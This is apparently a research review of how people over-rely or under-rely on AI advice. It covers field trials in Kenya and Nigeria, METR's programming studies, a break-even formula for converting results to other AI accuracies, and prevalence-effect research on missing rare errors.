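Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI tool. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer filled it in. It gave advice automatically, so officers couldn't consult it only for the patients they found difficult.

The trial comes close to measuring the harm a system causes in use, because it compares outcomes for ordinary patients with and without AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. So the tool is unlikely to have caused many extra treatment failures within the 14 days of follow-up. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare,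 and detecting a modest difference in them would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

But this result is a net effect. If bad advice harmed some patients and good advice helped as many others, the trial would show no difference. Measuring over-reliance requires looking at what officers did with the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs from red alerts, which the tool raised when the record suggested an incorrect or harmful decision. They judged 42 outputs to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, fewer than one per officer among the 52 who had the tool. The review left out cases where the tool should have raised an alert and didn't, so it doesn't give the tool's overall error rate.

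Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Across all 1,000 cases, the panel considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified. Since it rated only 82 outputs as neutral or worse, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice it considered safe. Officers therefore probably erred more often by making too little use of good advice. An experiment with only bad alerts could not have shown this.

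#### Nigeria: whether people can tell good advice from bad

The Nigerian study resembles a two-stage reliance experiment with real patients. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, received the model's feedback, and could then revise the plan. A physician independently saw and treated the same patient, so that bad advice could not hurt anyone. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one came after the feedback.

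The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the health workers did not filter out the less helpful advice. Yet the health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. They reported an error for only 0.5%, although having to document each error may have discouraged them from reporting more.

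This is some of the best evidence on over-reliance in ordinary cases, because it links each piece of advice to what the person did with it. It has two weaknesses. Health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they may have checked the advice less carefully than usual, and advice that differs from a physician's plan is not always wrong.

#### Software: tasks that never enter the experiment

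METR's trials used tasks that experienced programmers had planned to do anyway on their own open-source projects. The programmers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

By then, many programmers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. METR concluded that its new estimates are unreliable and probably understate how much time AI saves. Random assignment can't correct for the tasks programmers held back, because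 those tasks never entered the experiment.

The trials provide little evidence about over-reliance. Time spent on a task includes time spent repairing the AI's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often a programmer accepted faulty code. To find out, someone would have to review the finished code and trace its faults back to the AI's suggestions.

### Usage records and the questions people choose to ask

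METR's programmers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Usage records have the opposite problem, because they contain only what people chose to bring to the AI.

Suppose an accountant meets 1,000 questions in a month, 800 of them easy and 200 hard, and mostly consults an AI about the hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Questions in the usage record |
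|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 240 (80 easy, 160 hard) |
| She would be right without AI | 95% | 40% | 84% | 58% |
| The AI is wrong | 5% | 20% | 8% | 15% |

A random sample of the record gives an AI error rate of 15%, almost twice the 8% rate for her work as a whole. Both figures are correct, and the 15% is the right one for estimating the harm that AI does to her work today. If her employer installs a tool that comments on every question, as the Kenyan tool did with every patient, the 8% is more relevant. A usage record is a random sample of present use, which changes when the product or the rules at work change.

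Experimenters can measure this kind of selection. After describing each task, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about this task or a later one, and told them that the answer might count. They still assigned the chatbot at random. People wanted AI more often for tasks that were complex or had a right answer, and less often for moral ones. The chatbot's effect was no less favourable on the tasks for which people wanted it than on the others. This design shows which tasks people take to AI, and how AI affects the tasks they wouldn't have taken to it. But because participants could only choose between tasks, it doesn't show how often they would use AI if left to themselves.

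Selection causes a further problem when an experimenter shows logged questions to new participants. The original users often asked because they didn't know the answer. A new participant may know it and reject a wrong answer that the original user would have believed, which would make over-reliance look lower than it is in real use. To reduce this problem, the experimenter could recruit people with similar knowledge, or ask participants to bring their own questions, as METR did with tasks.

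Usage records also omit what the user would have answered alone, and often what she did with the AI's answer, so they can't replace an experiment. They can supply realistic items for one, including errors the AI made in real use.

### Rare errors and disputed answers

When items are unselected and the AI is accurate, each participant sees few errors or none. Researchers can still estimate an average over many people, but they learn almost nothing about any one person or about how people respond to a second or third mistake.

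Rare errors are also harder to identify. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and expert reviewers misjudge one answer in 20. They will correctly mark about 48 of the wrong answers as wrong, but they will also mark about 48 of the 950 right answers as wrong, so half of the items in the "AI-wrong" group are actually right. If people follow 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, the study will report an over-reliance rate of about 65% instead of 40%. With an AI that is wrong half the time, the same reviewers' labels would give a rate of 42.5%. Items therefore need a more accurate answer key when they are closer to the ordinary use of a good system.

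The Nigerian study shows how hard it can be to judge whether decisions from real use are correct. Academic doctors reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, chosen by the researchers because the physicians' ratings were high or had changed a lot. The academics found errors in the plans 16 percentage points less often after AI feedback. For the same patients, the physicians who had examined them found a difference of less than four points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training, but the physicians had met the patients, and Abaluck and colleagues can't say which group was right.

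They also arranged laboratory tests for three common conditions, a more objective standard. About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia had abnormal results, but the physicians had ordered a test for hardly any of them. An experimenter who used the physicians' plans as the answer key would have marked the AI wrong for recommending a test that these patients needed. But the laboratory results didn't favour the AI overall. After its feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they were no better at finding the patients who were ill.

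### Privacy and time

Items drawn from real use can contain private information. In the Kenyan study, researchers asked patients for written consent, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients refused. The tool removed identifying details before the model received a record. Users of a chatbot might be less willing to let strangers read their questions, especially about their health, debts or marriage, where wrong advice could do the most harm. If they withhold those questions, a random sample of the rest will miss them. Removing personal details protects people who agree, but it can remove facts that a participant needs to notice that the answer is wrong.

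Trials with ordinary cases are also slow. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025 and its results came out in 2026, when models much stronger than GPT-4o were available. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for their time, since newer models may make fewer or different mistakes.

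## Converting a result to another AI accuracy

Most of the experiments described so far gave participants more wrong advice than they would get in ordinary use. Their results can still help predict the effect of a more accurate AI if the researchers report how much correct advice helps people and how much wrong advice harms them.

### The net effect of advice

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. On the items where the AI is right, let *G* be people's accuracy with AI minus their unaided accuracy. On the items where it is wrong, let *L* be their unaided accuracy minus their accuracy with AI. A share *p* of the items brings the gain *G* and the rest bring the loss *L*, so the net effect of the advice on accuracy is

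*E* = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The advice breaks even when *E* is zero, which happens at

*p*₀ = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If right advice raises people's accuracy from 70% to 90% and wrong advice lowers it from 60% to 35%, then *G* is 20 percentage points and *L* is 25. In that case, the advice has no net effect on people's accuracy when the AI is right about 56% of the time.

| AI accuracy | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
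|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 12.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 10 points | +2 points |
| 95% | 19 points | 1.25 points | +17.75 points |

The same behaviour therefore produces a net loss when the AI is right half the time and a large gain when it is right 95% of the time.

Researchers don't always report *G* and *L*, but readers can often work them out. In the meal study, the AI and its explanations raised people's accuracy from 42% to 56% overall, but lowered it from 49% to 8% on the quarter of the questions that the AI got wrong. On the rest, accuracy must have risen from about 40% to 72%. *G* is therefore about 32 points and *L* is 41, so the break-even AI accuracy is 56%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would gain about 25 points instead of 14.

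The formula also works for comparing two interfaces. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showing people two matching verdicts on a car made them follow right advice 9.2 points more often and reject wrong advice 12.5 points less often. This raised their accuracy by 3.8 points, but the display raises accuracy only when the AI is right more than 58% of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, it would have lowered accuracy by almost two points.

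A study's result can't be converted to another AI accuracy if the study reports only how often people followed the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes people who follow two thirds of the advice from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong advice, and 33% if they reject only right advice.

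### When a loss costs more than a gain

The net effect counts every answer equally. If each loss costs *k* times as much as each gain, the effect becomes *pG* − *k*(1 − *p*)*L*, and the break-even point becomes

*p*₀ = *kL* / (*G* + *kL*)

In the first example, setting *k* to 20 raises the break-even AI accuracy from 56% to about 96%. An AI that is right 95% of the time still improves accuracy by 17.75 points, but its advice does net harm because the 1.25 points of losses now count as 25, more than the 19 points of gains.

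On a single item, spoiling a right answer does exactly as much harm as correcting a wrong one would prevent. Losses can do more harm than gains prevent if the AI's errors fall on more serious items or lead to worse mistakes. For example, an AI that assesses moles might mostly save patients from unnecessary biopsies, but occasionally lead a doctor to dismiss a melanoma. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, recommend performance measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error, because a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful.

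Because people may disagree about *k*, an experimenter can report the value at which the advice stops being worthwhile, which is *pG* divided by (1 − *p*)*L*. In the example, at an AI accuracy of 95%, this is about 15, so the advice is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a loss is less than about 15 times as bad as a gain.

### A study of physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

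The published counts are enough to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 473 | 467 |
| wrong | right | 171 | 110 |
| right | wrong | 48 | 31 |
| wrong | wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. In those, the number of right answers rose from 473 to 577, so *G* is 104/644, or 16.1 points. In the other 92, it fell from 48 to 31, so *L* is 17/92, or 18.5 points. With these values, the formula reproduces the observed net gain of 11.8 points and gives a break-even accuracy of 53%. CORA's advice stops being worthwhile when a loss is about six times as bad as a gain. If a loss were twenty times as bad, break-even would be 96% and the advice would do net harm.

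*L* is uncertain because it rests on only 17 lost answers. By itself, the margin of error that Chanda and colleagues report for RSR means *L* could be anywhere from 11 to 26 points, which puts break-even between 41% and 61%. The gain is also uncertain. No group reconsidered its answers without seeing CORA's, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

The AI's accuracy also depended on the choice of questions. The researchers drew them from the 45% of a larger collection for which CORA rated its search results as sufficient. Doctors using CORA at work would also ask questions without sufficient results. When Chanda and colleagues tested the same type of model on recent case reports, which it couldn't have seen in training, it answered 62% correctly. At that accuracy, the formula gives a gain of about three points instead of twelve. This estimate is rough because the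 case reports required free-text answers and might also be harder for physicians.

#### Why RAIR and RSR are not enough

The physicians accepted 64.3% of the right advice that contradicted their answers (RAIR) and rejected 64.6% of the wrong advice that contradicted their right answers (RSR). These rates don't determine *G* and *L*, because each covers only the cases where following or rejecting the advice could change the result. How common those cases are depends on what people know without AI.

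If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

*G* = (1 − *u*₁) × RAIR

*L* = *u*₂ × (1 − RSR)

where *u*₁ is unaided accuracy on the items the AI gets right, and *u*₂ is unaided accuracy on those it gets wrong. For the physicians, these were 73% and 52%. (They did abandon six right answers that CORA agreed with, which lowers *G* by about a point.) The table keeps their RAIR and RSR but changes how much they know:

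| Questions | Unaided accuracy, AI right | Unaided accuracy, AI wrong | *G* | *L* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (invented) | 50% | 20% | 32 points | 7 points | 18% |
| As in the study | 73% | 52% | 16 points | 18 points | 53% |
| Easier (invented) | 90% | 80% | 6 points | 28 points | 81% |

An experimenter who picks hard items can make the same advice look much more useful, even if people accept and reject it at the same rates. To make a result convertible to another AI accuracy, researchers need to report people's unaided accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong.

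#### How citations changed both rates

When physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, they were more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

| | A citation seemed to support the answer | None did |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| RSR | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Paying attention to the citations was sensible, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the answer, compared with 66% when they didn't. But physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers when CORA's wrong answer seemed to have support, and 2 of 25 when it didn't. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the ratings may partly reflect how convincing a physician already found the answer.

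### How much *G* and *L* vary between studies

The physicians accepted advice more readily than most participants do. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Across the datasets, *G* was about 5.5 points and *L* about 5.3, so the break-even AI accuracy was about 49%, compared with an actual average of 77%.

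Berger and colleagues also write accuracy with AI as an equation. Subtracting unaided accuracy from it gives the formula above in different symbols, except that they use one figure for unaided accuracy on all items. This can mislead, because people often struggle with the same items as the AI. For the physicians, it would give a *G* of 19 points, an *L* of 25, and a predicted gain of 13.3 points instead of the actual 11.8.

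Two other reanalyses allow comparisons between individual tasks. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses an older experiment in which 1,621 people either judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school questions. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer from the start. This design shows that *G* and *L* don't require a first answer from each person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counts all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer in seven medical datasets, and the last seven rows of this table come from those counts.

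| Task | AI accuracy | *G* (points) | *L* (points) | Net effect (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 6.3 | 10.9 | +3.5 | 63% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 11.3 | 13.2 | +7.4 | 54% |
| Law-school questions | 65% | 24.7 | 14.2 | +11.1 | 37% |
| Knee MRI scans | 80% | 2.8 | 6.5 | +1.0 | 70% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 12.1 | 4.4 | +7.1 | 27% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 9.8 | −7.8 | +9.4 | none |
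| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 83% | 7.5 | 8.3 | +4.9 | 53% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 81% | 4.8 | 6.7 | +2.6 | 58% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 4.6 | 10.2 | +1.6 | 69% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 8.5 | 10.3 | +3.4 | 55% |

In every row, people did better with AI than alone, although *L* is usually larger than *G*. If each loss counted twenty times, the break-even points would lie between 88% and 98%. The AI would then do net harm in every dataset except the spinal X-rays, where doctors improved slightly even when its advice was wrong. That exception is based on 64 decisions, and the doctors may have improved because they looked at the images a second time.

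The ECG and MRI rows show how much the effect of AI advice depends on what people know without it. Doctors reading MRI scans resisted wrong advice better, keeping 91% of their right answers compared with 86% for doctors reading ECGs. But they lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong, because they had more right answers to lose. Without AI, they were right on 73% of the scans it got wrong, while doctors reading ECGs were right on only 33% of the traces it got wrong. No single pair of values for *G* and *L* can therefore serve for AI advice in general.

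The same arithmetic applies to alternatives to advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently, and that a second person decides if they disagree. Compared with giving people advice, this procedure raised accuracy by 10.4 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points where the AI was wrong. It therefore improves on advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, or 96% if a loss counts twenty times as much as a gain. The AI's accuracy exceeded the first threshold in nine of the ten datasets and the second in none.

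### Whether people with AI beat the AI alone

Many researchers apply a stricter test, called synergy or complementarity, which is whether people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, when few studies used chatbots. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better.

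An experimenter can move a study from one group to the other by choosing the items. The next table uses the invented figures from the first example, in which correct advice raises accuracy from 70% to 90% and wrong advice lowers it from 60% to 35%.

| AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 62.5% | −2.5 points |
| 65% | 66.5% | 70.75% | +4.25 points |
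| 95% | 69.5% | 87.25% | −7.75 points |

In this example, people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone whenever the AI's accuracy is between 56% and 78%. If the AI is right 95% of the time in use, but the experimenter includes enough of its errors to lower its accuracy to 65%, the study will show synergy that doesn't exist in use.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an earlier experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone. The AI's accuracy can't explain why the combination did best only on the birds, but people's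 skill in judging its advice may well. Yet the advice improved people's accuracy more on the hotel reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points). A study can therefore find no synergy even when the advice helps people a lot.

Both explanations could be partly right. The review can't separate them, because it compares overall scores without breaking them down by whether the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers' tasks may not represent practical uses of AI. Their method gives more weight to studies with precise results across participants, but ignores how many items each study used, which was as few as 15 in some.

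Using few items can make synergy look more general than it is. On the 20 law-school questions, people with AI scored 4.3 points more than the AI alone, which beat people alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample of all similar questions, they found that the true advantage could be anywhere between −2 and 10 points. The loss from wrong advice was still clear after this correction. So the study shows that wrong advice misleads people on such questions, but not that people with AI would outperform the AI alone on a new set.

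Campagner and colleagues found no synergy in four of their seven datasets, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the doctors. They call this a dominance trap, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors. However, a more accurate AI also makes fewer errors for people to correct and gives more right answers for them to reject by mistake, even if their behaviour doesn't change. In the MRI study, the researchers simulated an AI with 80% accuracy. If its accuracy had been 75% and the doctors had behaved the same way, they would have beaten the AI by about 1.5 points and their own unaided accuracy by about half a point, which would have counted as synergy.

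Newer evidence shows much the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI's score alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. Again, AI helped people more when it was better than they were. None of these averages can replace *G* and *L* for a particular task, because they already reflect the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the items.

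### What the conversion assumes

The formula predicts the effect at a new AI accuracy only if *G* and *L* stay the same. People must treat each piece of advice as they did before, but they might become more or less careful when errors are rarer. The AI's right and wrong answers must also be of the same kind as before. The second condition holds if the experimenter draws items at random from those the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and changes only the proportions. It may fail if *p* changes because a new model replaces the old one.

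Two models with the same accuracy can have different effects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It found that people were more likely to do better than both the AI and themselves working alone when the AI's confidence was more informative. A new model with more informative confidence could therefore raise *G*, lower *L*, or both, without answering more questions correctly.

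A better model may also lose its obvious errors first, and the physician study suggests that this could raise *L*. Its figures imply that a citation seemed to support half of CORA's 92 wrong answers. Physicians lost 15 right answers to those 46 errors but only 2 to the other 46, so *L* was 33 points for errors that looked supported and 4 points for the rest.

Suppose a new version of CORA checks its sources better and corrects all 46 answers that had no apparent support. Its accuracy rises from 87.5% to about 94%. The table compares the formula's prediction with the result if physicians treated the remaining errors as they did in the study and accepted the corrected answers as often as other correct advice.

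| | Study | Formula's prediction | Only supported-looking errors remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from CORA | 92 | 46 | 46 |
| Net gain on CORA's right answers | 104 | 111 | 117 |
| Right answers lost to CORA's errors | 17 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Net effect on accuracy (points) | +11.8 | +14.0 | +13.9 |
| Net effect if a loss counts twenty times (points) | −32 | −8 | −25 |

The formula predicts overall accuracy almost perfectly, but only because two mistakes cancel out. It underestimates the gains, because physicians often didn't know the answers to the questions CORA now gets right. It also underestimates the losses, which fall by only two even though the number of errors halves. When losses count twenty times as much as gains, the second mistake matters far more, and the true harm is about three times what the formula predicts.

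In this example the better model still does less harm than the old one, because it makes no new errors. If a new model replaces obvious errors with fewer but more convincing ones, people could lose more right answers than before.

There is some evidence that subtler errors are harder to catch. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos and planted wrong ratings among the right ones. Experts caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. A smaller rating error may also do less damage, so errors that are harder to catch aren't always more harmful.

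It is less certain whether better models make subtler errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared language models of different sizes and found that larger ones had more knowledge at the start of an answer but deteriorated faster as it went on. The share of the error that was not reflected in the model's own uncertainty grew from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Those models are small by current standards, and the study didn't test whether people noticed the errors.

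An experimenter can guard against a change in the mix by measuring the loss separately for each kind of error. If *e*ₖ is the share of all items on which the AI makes an error of kind *k*, and *L*ₖ is the loss on those items, the net effect is

*E* = *pG* − Σ *e*ₖ *L*ₖ

For the physicians, errors that seemed to have support and errors that didn't each made up 6.25% of all answers. To predict the effect of a new model, a hospital could have experts review a sample of the model's answers and count the errors of each kind.

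## Checking whether the error rate changes behaviour

Converting a result to a different AI accuracy assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way however often the AI is wrong. There are two reasons to doubt this. People who see an AI make mistakes trust it less, so they accept less of its later advice. People who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one, so they overlook errors they could have caught. Both effects would make the over-reliance rate higher when errors are rare, so participants in a study with added errors would be more careful than people are in ordinary use.

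### How much a change in behaviour matters

Suppose people accept 55% of the AI's errors in a study where it is wrong 40% of the time, but 80% of its errors in ordinary use, where it is wrong 5% of the time. With these invented figures, the study would underestimate the share of errors people accept in ordinary use by 25 percentage points.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Study | Use, as predicted by reweighting | Use, with changed behaviour |
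|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Over-reliance rate | 55% | 55% | 80% |
| Errors accepted | 220 | 27.5 | 40 |

The raw study overstates the number of accepted errors more than fivefold, because it contains eight times as many errors as real use. But it understates the chance that users accept a given error, which is 80% in real use. Reweighting corrects the number of errors but keeps the study's over-reliance rate, so the reweighted prediction is almost a third too low.

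Which of these mistakes is worse depends on the decision. The raw count would badly mislead a hospital estimating how many patients a tool will harm in a year. But if the hospital relies on its doctors to catch one rare, fatal error, it needs to know that they will miss it 80% of the time.

An experimenter can put bounds on the true number of accepted errors without knowing how much behaviour changes. People can't accept more errors than the AI makes, so if rarer errors only make them less watchful, the true number in this example lies between 27.5 and 50. The reweighted figure is then too low by a factor of at most 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The range is wider when a study finds less over-reliance. If participants accepted only 20% of the AI's errors, the true number could be up to five times the prediction.

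### Losing trust after errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied how many errors people saw before deciding whether to use an AI tool. Their 577 American participants watched ten demonstrations in which the tool tried to draw a diagram from a written prompt. It failed in one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

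| Error rate in the demonstrations | Mean bid | Average winnings at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Seeing more errors lowered the bids by only six cents, while the average winnings in the last column fall by 20 cents. So people reacted in the expected direction, but only about a third as strongly as the error rates alone would justify. However, they had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

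Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Mean bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

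The bids measured willingness to pay for the tool, not the ability to detect its errors. Participants bid before the tool had produced anything, and they never had to judge whether a diagram was right. Someone who bids less might use the tool less often but still accept whatever it produces. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors reduce trust, but it can't show how much they reduce over-reliance.

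*Adjust for Trust* provides a more direct link, because its doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. But the study didn't assign their level of trust, so something else may have differed between the moments of high and low trust. A survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), has a similar weakness. Students who had come across several citations invented by an AI rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had come across none. Finding invented citations may have made students more careful, or students who were already careful may have found more of them.

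#### How long the caution lasts

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a test on the screen in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the test in two. Participants caught about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure. But timing seemed to matter, as they caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

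These results come from very few people, 12 in one case and six in the other, and some defects were much easier to find than others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If caution does fade this quickly, adding errors to a study will keep people alert most of the time. At a 40% error rate, the chance that at least one of the three preceding items was wrong is 78%, compared with 14% at a 5% error rate.

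### Missing what is rare

Evidence that people stop looking for rare errors comes mainly from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. When someone checks AI advice, the AI's errors are the targets. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

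Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) and one with targets on about half of the trials. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the criterion). If *H* is the share of targets people report, *F* is the share of false alarms, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

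sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because the shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

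#### Accepting more, or telling less apart

In signal detection terms, the over-reliance rate is the miss rate and the under-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate. Suppose each question has two possible answers and people in the invented study also rejected 10% of right advice. If only their criterion changes in ordinary use, they will accept more right advice as well as more errors. If they check less carefully and their sensitivity falls, they may accept more errors but still reject 10% of right advice.

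| Per 1,000 decisions | Study | Use, as predicted by reweighting | Use, only the criterion changes | Use, sensitivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 55% | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 220 | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Right advice rejected | 60 | 95 | 22 | 95 |
| All wrong answers | 280 | 122.5 | 62 | 135 |

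The same rise in over-reliance halves the number of wrong answers in one case and increases it by a tenth in the other. An experimenter who records only responses to wrong advice can't tell these cases apart.

The table also shows that missing more errors when they are rare can be sensible. When 95% of the advice is right, most of a suspicious person's objections will be mistaken. The change in criterion adds 12.5 accepted errors and prevents about 73 needless rejections, so it does more harm than good only if accepting an error is more than about six times as bad as rejecting good advice.

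#### Very rare kinds of error

How often people miss a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, rather than on how rare targets are overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time may likewise make dozens of kinds of error, each very rare. A study with a realistic error rate could still make errors too easy to catch if they were all of one kind.

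#### The role of feedback

In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected, the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who keeps answering "no target" and hearing that this is correct learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, she can't tell whether targets are rare or she is missing them.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same pattern with medical images. Novices and medical professionals had to spot blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, there was little or no change. Novices who had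 the feedback first stayed reluctant in the next part of the experiment, even though the feedback had stopped and the share of blast cells was back to 50%.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested the effect of feedback in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users got feedback on a third of the images, and the researchers set the share of blast cells among these at either 20% or 50%. Blast cells always made up 20% of the images without feedback. When the share among images with feedback was also 20%, users missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the images without feedback. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

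So what people experience on some items can change how they treat others. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback, because the change also raised the share of blast cells among all the images from 20% to 30%, and users had no AI advice. Still, it suggests that practice items with feedback and many AI errors could make participants unusually watchful on the main items, even if those have a realistic error rate.

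Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which only 10% of the cells were blast cells and students missed 51% of them. When the researchers combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the miss rate rose, because most students made the same mistake.

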